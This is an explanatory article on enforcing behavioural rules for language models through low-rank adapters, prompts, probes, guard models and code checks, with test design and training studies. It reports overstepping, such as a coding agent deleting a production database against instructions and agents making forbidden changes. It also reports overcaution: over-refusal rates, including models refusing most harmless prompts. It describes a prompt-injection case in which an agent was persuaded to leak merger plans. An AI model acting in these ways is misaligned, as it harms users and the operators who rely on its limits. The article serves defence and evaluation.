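# Building Behavioural Constraints into Model Weights with Low-Rank Adapters, or Enforcing Them at Runtime

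## What a behavioural constraint, a low-rank adapter and a runtime check are

A behavioural constraint is a fixed rule about what a language model must or must not do. It might require the model to refuse a certain kind of request, or forbid an agent (a model that acts through software tools) from moving money without a person's approval. Developers can enforce such a rule in two broad ways. They can train it into the model, often with a low-rank adapter, which is a small set of extra numbers added to the model's own. Or they can leave the model as it is and add a runtime check, which inspects requests, answers, internal states or actions while the system runs and can block or change them.

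Many systems use both. OpenAI trains its models to respond safely, then adds separate layers that look for unsafe inputs and outputs (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A developer with one rule to enforce still has to decide where to put it. The decision affects how long users wait, how much work it takes to change the rule later, and whether the rule survives further training.

### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal training

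A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a long series of matrix multiplications. The entries of those matrices are the weights, and even a modest model has billions of them. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, which shifts the weights until the wanted answers become more probable. In refusal training, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) use this method in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. The trained model has a stronger tendency to refuse such requests, but it contains no written rule that anyone could look up or edit, so developers have to test the model to find out how strong the tendency is.

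Before releasing a chat model, developers commonly train it to refuse many kinds of harmful requests. Using an adapter to add a single rule afterwards is a different operation, so findings from experiments on broad refusal training may not apply to it.

### The low-rank adapter

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation at Microsoft for reasons of storage and cost. They wanted to adapt GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, to many separate tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the model each time, which for GPT-3 means 350 gigabytes. They guessed that the change a task requires is much simpler than the model itself, so they froze the original weights and trained only a compact correction to them. In the notation now usual:

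W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, and W′ is its replacement. B has d rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing it by r lets a developer change the rank without searching again for a good learning rate. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model behaves just like the original until the first training step.

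A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the full matrix. At rank 1, it adjusts 8,192. Rank 16 is a realistic choice, since Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, found that it was the median rank among 7,051 public adapters for seven base models. A rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, has about 3 million numbers in total, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two of the matrices in each GPT-3 layer, which cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions then took up about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would have needed 35 terabytes.

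The rank also limits what an adapter can do. BA is a sum of r pieces, each made from one column of B and one row of A. Each piece measures how far the input points in the direction given by its row, then adds a proportional amount of its column to the output. An adapter makes r such additions per matrix, so one at rank 1 and sixteen at rank 16. Even a low rank may be enough for a distinction as subtle as that between forbidden and permitted requests, because the original weights already compute most of the representation of the request, and the adapter may only have to link that representation to a different answer. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found rank 1 sufficient for refusal training on the reasoning models they tested.

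In Thinking Machines' experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized data sets but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Examples for a single rule will normally fit well within that capacity.

### Merged and separate adapters

A developer who merges an adapter computes W′ once and stores it in place of W. The model keeps its old size and speed, and the correction applies to every request. But Kliukovkin points out that each copy of the weights then serves only one adapter. A provider with fifty customers and fifty sets of rules would need fifty copies of the model. It also could no longer process different customers' requests together in one batch, which is how servers use their hardware efficiently.

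With a separate adapter, the server leaves W unchanged and computes the correction separately for each input. It can use a different adapter for each request, even within the same batch. The extra arithmetic grows with r(d + k). For the matrix above at rank 16, the adapter adds 131,072 multiplications per token (a word or piece of a word) to the 16.8 million for W itself. However, the delays reported in *EpiLoRA* (2026) are larger than such ratios suggest.

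For someone enforcing a rule, the more important difference is how easily the adapter can be removed. Anyone who controls the server can remove a separate adapter by not loading it, whether they are an operator who wants to change the rule or someone else who wants to avoid it. A merged adapter can't be removed this way. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA from the merged weights recovers W, but this works only for someone who has kept B and A.

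Merging can also change behaviour slightly. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits, so adding a small correction to a large weight rounds some of the correction away. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained models to stop changing their answers in response to hints in the prompt. Merging the adapters into 16-bit weights changed the results of 48 of 51 trained versions by more than a tolerance the researchers had set in advance. Strictly speaking, a developer who tests a model with a separate adapter and then ships the merged version has tested a different model from the one shipped.

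### The places where a rule can live

The six places considered here for a behavioural constraint are merged weights, separate adapters, the policy prompt, the hidden-state probe, the guard model and the deterministic check on actions. The rule "Each transfer must not exceed $500", from *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), shows how they differ.

In a policy prompt, the developer writes that sentence into the text that accompanies every request. This takes almost no work to set up, and the developer can change the limit by editing a line. Although the rule arrives at runtime, the prompt is not a runtime check in the sense used here, because it cannot inspect or block anything. Enforcement depends entirely on the model's compliance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a prompt makes some actions less likely, but no mechanism stops a forbidden action if the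 agent proposes it anyway. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing.

Shang and colleagues tested how well a prompt enforces rules like the $500 limit by giving an agent requests designed to provoke violations. When the prompt left the rules out, the agent had no way of knowing them, and forbidden actions went through in more than 98% of the test episodes. With the rules in the prompt, the figure fell to between 13 and 15%, but the agent also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. The drop in violations is large, but the remaining rate is still far too high for a bank. Relying on the prompt is common nonetheless. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 14 policy layers in production systems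 and finds that 5 of them rely on the model following its prompt.

A rule trained into the weights also depends on the model's compliance. Training may make compliance more reliable, but Baracaldo argues that no method has yet made it fully reliable, and that even a well-trained model should count as only one layer of defence.

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest design, which takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token, averages over all the tokens and compares the result with a threshold. The model already computes the activations, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. Google uses probes in its deployed Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.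 Probes suit rules about the kind of thing a user is asking for. A probe would be an odd choice for enforcing a $500 limit, because the amount can be read directly from the text.

A guard model is a separate model that classifies requests, answers or proposed actions as allowed or not. OpenAI distinguishes two kinds. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and is not given the policy, so developers must retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take the written policy as input along with the material to classify, so developers can revise the policy by rewriting it. However, OpenAI has observed that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Because either kind of guard is separate from the assistant, developers can update, calibrate and monitor it without changing the assistant, according to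 *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), but it will still sometimes misclassify what it checks.

A deterministic check is code or logic that always gives the same result on the same facts. For the transfer rule, it compares the amount in the proposed call with 500 and blocks the call if the amount is larger. The wording of the request cannot change that comparison. A check can also take earlier events into account. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a rule that blocks an outgoing email if both untrusted input and sensitive data have already reached the agent. In the same experiments, an agent whose only safeguard was a prompt telling it not to leak data sent top-secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials, because the attacker presented the request as a mandatory compliance audit. Five trials of one attack is a small sample, but it illustrates a kind of persuasion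 that has no effect on code.

Deterministic checks are limited by what they can express. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a gate on an agent's actions can enforce a rule of the form "this never happens" only if its memory is enough to distinguish permitted histories from forbidden ones. Someone must also have written the rule as code, and the facts it needs must be available before the action takes place. Shang and colleagues say they trained a guard model because many policies exist only as prose. Some policies cannot be written as code at all. Baracaldo gives the example of a rule against sycophancy, a term whose scope researchers still dispute, and for which a probabilistic method is the best available.

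A runtime check enforces a rule only if it is placed where every action has to pass through it. If the agent chooses when to call the check, it may skip the call. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* makes this distinction between enforced and voluntary compliance.

### Three access settings

Which of these places a developer can use depends on who runs the model and who may train it.

In the simplest arrangement, the provider hosts the model, and everyone else sends it text and receives text back. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model by supplying examples, which the provider uses to train a tuned version that it then runs for them. Google currently offers this. *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains the process for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google Cloud lists adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for tuning Gemini models. OpenAI is closing its self-serve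 fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on 7 May 2026, and active existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base model.

In the remaining setting, someone else holds the weights. For example, anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models under a licence that permits use, modification and deployment.

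| Place for the rule | Provider hosts the model | Provider hosts, customers fine-tune | Someone else holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged weights | Provider | Provider; customer training may weaken the rule | Original developer, until the holder retrains |
| Separate adapter | Provider | Provider, or customer through the provider's service | Holder, who may leave it out |
| Policy prompt | Provider and customer | Provider and customer | Holder |
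| Hidden-state probe | Provider | Provider | Holder |
| Guard model | Provider, or customer around its own application | Provider, or customer around its own application | Holder |
| Deterministic check on actions | Whoever operates the tools | Whoever operates the tools | Whoever operates the tools |

A developer who releases weights can therefore no longer rely on most of the list. Probes, guards and prompts run only if the new holder chooses to run them. Of the places inside the model, only the merged weights are certain to be in the released file. The bottom row is an exception, because a bank that refuses transfers above $500 at its own interface will refuse them whichever model proposes them, even if someone has changed that model's weights.

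## Writing the rule and the test that will judge it

Suppose a bank wants its customer-service assistant to obey two rules, "never give individual investment advice" and "never refund more than $500 without approval". A programmer can write the refund rule as a line of code, but someone has to read each answer to judge whether it breaks the advice rule. The bank therefore has to enforce and test the two rules differently.

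### A rule about an action and a rule about content

To pay a refund, the assistant has to call a tool. The call reaches the bank's server as a set of typed fields, each with a name and a fixed kind of value, such as a number or a date. The programmer can therefore write the refund rule as a predicate, a condition that comes out true or false for any values of those fields:

block if amount > 500 and not approved

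Even this short line requires decisions that the English sentence leaves open. Two refunds of $300 on the same purchase together exceed the limit, so "amount" should probably mean everything refunded on that purchase so far plus the new request. The amount also has to be in dollars, or a refund of £450 will be treated as $450 and allowed. "Approved" should mean that the bank's own approval system holds a record for this refund and this amount. If the assistant fills in that field itself, a customer who convinces it that a manager has already agreed will get the money. Once the bank has settled these points, nobody has to interpret the rule when a refund request comes in. Specialised languages exist for writing such rules, but ordinary code is enough for this one.

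The advice rule has no fields to compare, because whether the assistant's text is individual investment advice depends on its meaning and on what the customer has said. "Bond funds usually fluctuate less than share funds" is general information. The same sentence comes much closer to advice if the customer has just written, "I'm 62, I have $80,000 in savings and I have to choose today." A filter that looks for "you should buy" would miss "people in your position normally go for the bond fund" and block the harmless tip "you should buy your euros before you travel".

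The bank can still make the rule more precise. It might forbid using the customer's circumstances to recommend buying, selling or holding a particular investment, while allowing general explanations of products, fees and risks. Worked examples of allowed and forbidden answers also help. These steps reduce the number of doubtful cases, but a person or a model still has to decide whether each answer breaks the rule.

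### A tendency and an enforced condition

Training makes a model less likely to break a rule. This can be measured by the violation rate, the share of applicable cases in which the system breaks the rule. Suppose training lowers the violation rate for the advice rule to 0.1%, far below the 13 to 15% that Shang and colleagues measured for an agent with its rules in the prompt. If the assistant handles 200,000 applicable requests a day, it still gives forbidden advice 200 times a day.

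Persistent users make this worse. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice attempts are not independent, because people learn which phrasings work and reuse them.

A predicate is a deterministic check, so it has no failure rate of this kind. It can fail only if its inputs are wrong or its coverage is incomplete. An input is wrong, for example, if an approval record is attached to the wrong refund. Coverage is incomplete if the assistant can also send customers "goodwill payments" through a tool that nobody connected to the check. Every goodwill payment above $500 then goes through, which is a violation rate of 100% on that route.

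For the refund rule, a few dozen well-chosen cases are more useful than thousands of random ones. The bank should list every tool that can move money and test each with amounts of $500.00 and $500.01, with a missing or expired approval, and with two simultaneous requests. The predicate doesn't cover what the assistant says, so the assistant could still tell a customer that a blocked $700 refund is on its way.

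No such list of cases could be complete for the advice rule, so the bank has to estimate the violation rate from a carefully designed sample.

### Forbidden requests and their legitimate twins

An assistant that refuses every question about money will never give investment advice, so a test made only of forbidden requests would give it a perfect score. The test therefore needs to pair each forbidden request with a similar but legitimate one that the assistant should fulfil. The forbidden requests show how often the assistant breaks the rule (the violation rate), and the legitimate ones show how often it refuses when it should help (the over-refusal rate).

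| Rule | Forbidden case | Legitimate twin |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | "I'm 62 with $80,000 in savings. Should I put it in your bond fund?" | "I'm 62 with $80,000 in savings. What does your bond fund charge?" |
| Advice | "My son hates risk. Which of your funds should he buy?" | "My son hates risk. What do the risk ratings on your funds mean?" |
| Refund | $740, and the customer says a manager approved it, but no record exists | $740, with a matching approval record |
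| Refund | $500.01, no approval | $500.00, no approval |

The two requests in a pair should differ only in the feature the rule is about. If every forbidden request mentioned the customer's age and none of the permitted ones did, a model could pass the test by refusing anyone who mentions their age, and the bank would find out only when customers complained.

Scale Labs notes that benchmarks for over-refusal are often separate from those that measure resistance to misuse. Its *FORTRESS* (2025) benchmark measures both, using 500 dangerous prompts on national security and public safety and 500 harmless look-alikes. Each model gets a risk score and an over-refusal score out of 100, and lower is better on both. Among the models of that time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 14.09 but an over-refusal score of 21.8. DeepSeek-R1 almost never refused a harmless prompt, with a score of 0.06,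 but had the highest risk score, 78.05. Either model would look excellent on a test that measured only its better side. The trade-off varies between models. OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69 for risk and 5.2 for over-refusal, so it was somewhat riskier than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but refused far fewer harmless prompts.

### What paired tests showed about Nemotron

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes a recent example of safety training judged in this way, using NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models. It begins with an analyst at a defence agency who uses a model on a closed network. The analyst asks for a summary of public reports about an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. There is no provider-run filter, so the model itself has to help with the summary and decline the other request.

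One of the company's tests resembles the advice rule. It concerns profiling, which here means scoring or sorting people by traits the model has guessed, such as religion or national origin. Ranking job applicants by interview score is legitimate, but noting which of them are probably foreign-born is not. As with investment advice, telling the difference requires understanding the request. Scale AI wrote 260 profiling requests and, for each, a lawful version of the same task without the profiling. It then trained Nemotron 3.5 Bolt by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives scores and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well.

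Bolt declined 8% of the profiling requests on the first try before training and 59% afterwards. It completed 99.8% of the lawful twins both times. The model had evidently learned something about profiling itself, because a general reluctance to handle personal data would have lowered its completion rate on the twins. It also declined 54% of profiling requests in tenant screening and enforcement, two areas absent from its training data. All this took 27 hours of GPU time and cost about $186. Even so, Bolt failed to decline 41% of the profiling requests, which is far too many if training is the only safeguard.

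The FORTRESS results show a drawback that the profiling twins did not. For this test, Scale AI trained a different model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, in stages. It began with supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, on a mixture of dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts. It later added direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in a pair more probable relative to the worse one.

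| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, thinking on | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8 | no increase |
| After all stages | 15.3 | 12.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the risk score by 5 points without adding refusals. The later stages lowered it by another 5.5 points, but the finished model refused about 22 more of the 500 harmless prompts than the original model did. Since those prompts were deliberately written to resemble harmful ones, ordinary users would probably meet fewer refusals than the 12.5% rate suggests. A bank can judge whether the extra safety is worth turning customers away only if it has measured both the risk and the refusals.

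"Thinking on" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. With thinking off, training reduced Lightning's risk score from 56.4 to 38.1, which is still higher than the untrained model's score with thinking on. A developer who tests a model in one mode and ships it in the other could badly misjudge its risk.

Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning all work with either low-rank adapters or full training of the weights. The method names do not show whether Scale AI used adapters, so its figures are evidence about safety training in general, not about adapters in particular.

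### How many clean cases a claim needs

If the bank runs its forbidden requests and finds no violations, the violation rate may still be above zero, because a small test can easily miss a rare failure.

Let p be the true violation rate and n the number of independent test cases. Each case comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so all n come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

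(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true violation rate were higher than 3/n, a test of n cases would find at least one violation more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. With 3,000 clean cases the bound is 0.1%, and with 500, the number of dangerous prompts in FORTRESS, it is 0.6%.

At 200,000 applicable requests a day, 3,000 clean cases are still compatible with 200 violations a day. Supporting a claim of no more than one a day would take 600,000 clean cases. Testing alone can hardly establish such low rates for a trained tendency, which is the practical reason to prefer a predicate wherever the rule allows one.

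A single violation raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the bank would need roughly 4,700 cases to support the same 0.1% bound. It can't retrain the model on the failed case and report a clean result from the same test. Developers need fresh cases to measure the model once they have used the old ones to improve it.

The upper bound holds only if the cases are independent. A developer can easily get to 3,000 cases by having a model reword 30 requests a hundred times each. If all the rewordings of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the test contains little more than 30 independent cases, and the upper bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, so a developer who tests with ordinary customer questions learns very little about how often the rule will fail when someone is trying to break it.

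Over-refusal is easier to measure because it is usually more common. If a model refuses about 10% of 500 twins, the margin of error is roughly 2.6 percentage points.

### Who decides that a case is a violation

The calculation so far assumes that the bank recognises every violation in its test. The bank can check refunds by looking at which payments went out, but to check advice it has to read the answers. With thousands of answers, it will probably use a model judge, a language model that reads each conversation and returns pass or fail.

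Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested how far such judges can be trusted. The study used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. Two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, handled 90 tasks 24 times in total each, which produced 2,160 conversations. Im then graded every conversation in several ways:

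- Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final state of the database and the agent's actions with a correct answer prepared in advance.
- A model judge reads the conversation and the log of tool calls. In a variant, it also receives the policy.
- An action check, which is ordinary code, compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

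The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded the same conversation twice. But it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of conversations, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 that native scoring failed. In one of those, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the exchange ended politely, and the judge passed the conversation.

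To find out which method was right, two people labelled 120 of the conversations. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. The action check caught all 11, which is unsurprising because an unexpected change was part of the definition of those cases. A fairer comparison uses all 53 conversations in which the labellers thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. Native scoring caught 40 of these, the action check caught 24, and the GPT-4.1-mini judge caught between 6 and 9, depending on its input.

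Most of the errors the action check missed were cases where a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. A test of the refund rule would miss the same kinds of error if it recorded only whether a refund took place, so it also has to record the amount and the approval.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better but was too strict when given the policy. Without the policy, it caught 34 of the 53 wrong decisions but passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught 51 of the 53 and all 11 forbidden changes, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations that the people had judged entirely correct. This is the same over-refusal problem, now in the grader, and Im could detect it only because the labelled sample included good conversations as well as bad ones.

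Im also tried using a model to stop forbidden changes while the agent was running. Without this safeguard, the agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of conversations. Adding a GPT-4.1-mini verifier, which gave the agent chances to correct itself and forced a stop if it could not, did not produce a statistically significant reduction. This may be partly because the verifier received a digest with only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail conversation, the status of an order appeared at character 950, so the verifier did not receive it. The verifier rejected a legitimate change five times, and the system ended the conversation. An exact predicate that depended on the same missing field would have made the same mistake.

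The most worrying result for the advice rule is that the two human labellers, who had read the same policy documents, agreed in only 65% of conversations on whether the agent had complied. After they met to settle on a common criterion and relabelled everything, they agreed on 74%. Much of that agreement could have arisen by chance, since both marked most conversations as compliant. None of the automated methods predicted the final compliance labels better than always answering "compliant".

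Before training anything, the bank should therefore have two compliance staff independently label the same sample of answers. If they often disagree, the definition of advice needs more work, and no model can be expected to follow it reliably. Once they mostly agree, the bank can use their labels to measure how many violations a model judge misses, and repeat the measurement when fine-tuning changes how the assistant writes.

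The miss rate then goes into the sample-size calculation. If the judge catches a share s of the violations, a clean result on n cases supports an upper bound of about 3/(ns) on the violation rate. With a judge that catches half of them, 3,000 apparently clean cases support a bound of 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for a perfect judge. A judge that wrongly fails 2% of acceptable answers will also flag about 60 of them in a test of 3,000 cases, which contains only about three violations if the true rate is 0.1%. Someone at the bank has to read all the flagged answers to find the real violations.

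## Training a low-rank adapter to follow the rule

The bank can enforce its refund limit in code, so it needs to train the model only on the advice rule. To train an adapter, the bank has to collect examples, choose an objective (the quantity that training improves), decide which matrices to adapt and at what rank, decide when to stop, and check what else has changed in the model.

### Making the examples

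The simplest training set pairs each forbidden request with a refusal, and it can be very small. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, used 80 harmful requests, answered with eight short refusals in rotation, and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers from GPT-4o. The researchers trained a rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, and the MLP matrices, which process each token separately. Training took three passes through the data, or about 60 weight updates. They merged the adapter into the model's weights before testing.

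The harmless half of such a set is essential. For comparison, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) trained adapters on refusals alone, using about 700 examples for each of five categories of harm on six models. The 30 resulting models refused 93 to 100% of harmful prompts, but also 18.6 to 99.2% of harmless ones. Nothing in refusal-only data penalises an unnecessary refusal, so a model that refuses everything fits it perfectly. The bank should therefore train on legitimate twins as well as forbidden requests, and keep both separate from the pairs reserved for testing.

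It also matters who writes the answers to the harmless twins. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026), from the company Multiverse Computing, compared two sources. It measured over-refusal with XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words. The trained model refused 15.2% of the safe prompts when the twins' answers came from an outside data set, and 5.2% when the model had written the answers itself and a guard model had confirmed that they were not refusals. Both the source and the checking changed, so either could be responsible for the difference. Still, a model's own answers are a natural choice for training examples where its behaviour should not change.

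Zhang (2026) tested how much the wording of the answers matters in *Beyond Creed*. A teacher model wrote four sets of 130 examples based on the same safety commitments. Each set had 100 refusals, and the other 30 examples were ordinary answers in every set but the third. The first set reflected a plain list of twelve rules. The second presented the rules as the creed of an invented faith to which the assistant belonged. The third replaced 20 of the creed set's ordinary answers with passages in which the assistant described its own nature and commitments. The fourth removed all mention of faith and identity and used a direct, professional tone. Zhang trained a rank-16 adapter on each set for 100 steps, then measured how many of 320 requests from the HarmBench collection each model refused.

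| Training answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.8% | 59.4% | 50.9% |
| Plain rules | 64.1% | 61.3% | 52.8% |
| Creed | 67.8% | 62.8% | 57.5% |
| Creed and self-description | 63.7% | 63.4% | 54.1% |
| Direct, no identity | 74.4% | 74.1% | 76.9% |

The direct wording raised refusals by 19.1 points on average, against 3.3 for the plain rules. Repeating the Llama training with other random seeds changed the results by only about a point. The direct answers were also shorter and more decisive, so it is less clear which feature of the wording helped. Some of the gain may also come from refusing indiscriminately. Zhang argues against this because all four versions scored similarly on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, but a model can do well on such tests and still turn away legitimate customers. A few of the responses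 counted as refusals for Gemma were requests for more information. The bank could reasonably start with short, direct refusals, but it would need twins to tell whether they work for the right reason.

### Choosing the objective

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the example answer, given the request and the tokens before it. The loss is the sum of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each one. This method suits refusals, where the developer knows what the answer should look like.

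For harmless requests, a developer may care more about preserving the model's original behaviour than about getting a particular answer. López-Ávila and colleagues therefore used a different loss for those examples, which penalises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and adapted models' next-token probabilities. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Switching the adapter off recovers the original model, so computing this loss doesn't require a second copy in memory.

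Preference pairs go further and show the model what to avoid. Each pair has one request and two answers. For a forbidden request, the better answer might decline to pick a fund and explain the charges, while the worse one recommends the bond fund. For the legitimate twin, the better answer helps and the worse one refuses, so one data set can penalise both kinds of error. Direct preference optimisation, which Scale AI used in the later stages of its Nemotron training, minimises

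−log σ(β[c(better) − c(worse)])

where c(y) is the change in the log-probability of answer y since training began, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training insists on the preference. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Training can therefore succeed by making the bad answer less likely without making the good one more likely, and the bank should look at what the model actually writes.

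### Distilling a policy prompt

The bank may already have a prompt that makes the model follow the advice rule fairly well. In policy distillation, also called context distillation, the model first answers with the policy in its prompt and is then trained to give the same answer without the policy. The model with the policy in its prompt is the teacher, and the model without it is the student.

In the older form, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to reproduce them. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, instead let the student write. Each step goes as follows:

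1. The student receives a request x without the policy c and writes an answer y.
2. The teacher receives the policy, the request and the student's answer, and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position.
3. Training adjusts the student to reduce the average over all positions t of KL(student(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ teacher(· | c, x, y₍<t₎)).

Suppose the student begins, "At 62, you should". With the policy in its prompt, the teacher gives a low probability to the next words of a recommendation, and training lowers the student's probability to match. This corrects the student's own mistakes, which may never appear in answers written by the teacher.

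Ye and colleagues tried this with a prompt for classifying online posts as harmful or acceptable. Llama-3.1-8B was right 70.7% of the time with no prompt, 75.3% with the prompt, 77.2% after the older form of distillation and 79.6% after theirs. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the two forms were about equal, at 83.3% and 83.1%. A student can outperform its prompted teacher because it has also been trained on the task. Ye and colleagues also found that freezing the teacher worked better than updating it along with the student. On a medical task, Qwen2.5-3B reached 56.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.0% with a changing one. These results all concern labelling content correctly, which is easier to specify than keeping to a rule while a customer argues.

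Distillation also copies the prompt's failures. A student that perfectly imitated the prompted agents in the tests by Shang and colleagues would break the rules as often as they did. A developer can instead check the teacher's answers and train only on the good ones. López-Ávila and colleagues did this by instructing the teacher to refuse and using a guard model to check its answers. After one attempt, 19.88% of their forbidden prompts had no acceptable refusal. Dropping those prompts might have removed the hardest cases, so the researchers retried them with progressively stronger instructions until only 0.20% were left.

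A cautious bank might train the rule into the model and also keep the policy in the prompt, but this can reduce accuracy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, distilled prompts into models in 14 configurations, covering classification, medical questions, games and mathematics, and then put the prompts back. Accuracy fell in 8 of the 14, and in those the prompt often overturned answers that had been correct without it. Ordinary distillation trains the student only without the prompt, so it does not constrain how the student behaves with the prompt. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the student's answers with and without the prompt reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 configurations, by 7.2 points on average over all 14. Wang and colleagues trained all the weights, so the size of the effect may differ for adapters, but a developer who plans to keep the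 prompt can easily test the model with and without it.

Researchers are also working on networks that generate an adapter directly from text, as in *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) and, for safety policies, *Compliance2LoRA* (2026).

### Choosing the rank and the layers

Xue and Mirzasoleiman provide the most detailed evidence on rank and layers. They studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Training a model to reason often weakens its earlier safety training, and restoring safety afterwards tends to make the reasoning worse, a loss researchers call the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman asked whether an adapter could avoid it.

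The researchers used three models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1: Qwen versions with 7 and 14 billion weights and a Llama version with 8 billion. The training data paired harmful requests with a one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. They trained each model once by updating all its weights, for 5 epochs (full passes through the data), and once with a rank-1 adapter on the MLP matrices, for 10 epochs. They tested safety on the 310 requests of the StrongREJECT benchmark and a second set covering 14 categories of harm, with a guard model as judge. They tested reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and two sets of programming tasks, averaging accuracy over eight attempts per question.

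Both methods made the models much safer. Full fine-tuning clearly reduced reasoning accuracy, while the adapters left it close to the original level. With the adapters, the 14B model lost a little on programming and the 8B model a little on mathematics, while the 7B model improved slightly across the tasks.

Most of the weight change from fully fine-tuning the 14B model was probably unnecessary for safety, and some of it may have damaged the model's reasoning. The evidence is the stable rank of the change, which roughly measures how many directions it uses. Any matrix can be broken down into independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. It is close to 1 if one direction dominates, and 50 if fifty directions are equally strong. The changes to most layers had a stable rank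 of about 40 to 100, but earlier research had found that one or a few directions largely control refusal.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then looked for the smallest adapter that would do, using the 14B model:

- Rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best combination of safety and reasoning of all the ranks they tried.
- Adapting the attention matrices as well as the MLP brought no clear benefit.
- Within the MLP, it was enough to adapt the up-projection, the matrix that expands each token's representation. On programming tasks this did better than adapting the whole MLP, while the down-projection alone did noticeably worse.
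- Of the model's 48 layers, adapting only layers 17 to 32 worked about as well as adapting all of them on mathematics and science, and slightly less well on programming. Early or late layers gave worse results.

A developer could take a low-rank adapter on the middle up-projections as a starting point, though only one model supports the details.

### Why spare rank can do damage

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory that replaces the language model with linear regression. A single matrix W turns inputs into outputs. It starts as Θ_base, the exact solution to a base task that stands for reasoning. Training then fits W to a second task, which stands for refusal and has the solution Θ_ft. The two tasks use perpendicular sets of input directions, and the inputs for each task contain a little noise in all other directions.

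Full fine-tuning converges to Θ_ft and forgets the base task completely because of the noise. During the second task, the parts of W that served the base task receive only noise, which they turn into small errors. Training removes these errors by deleting those parts of W.

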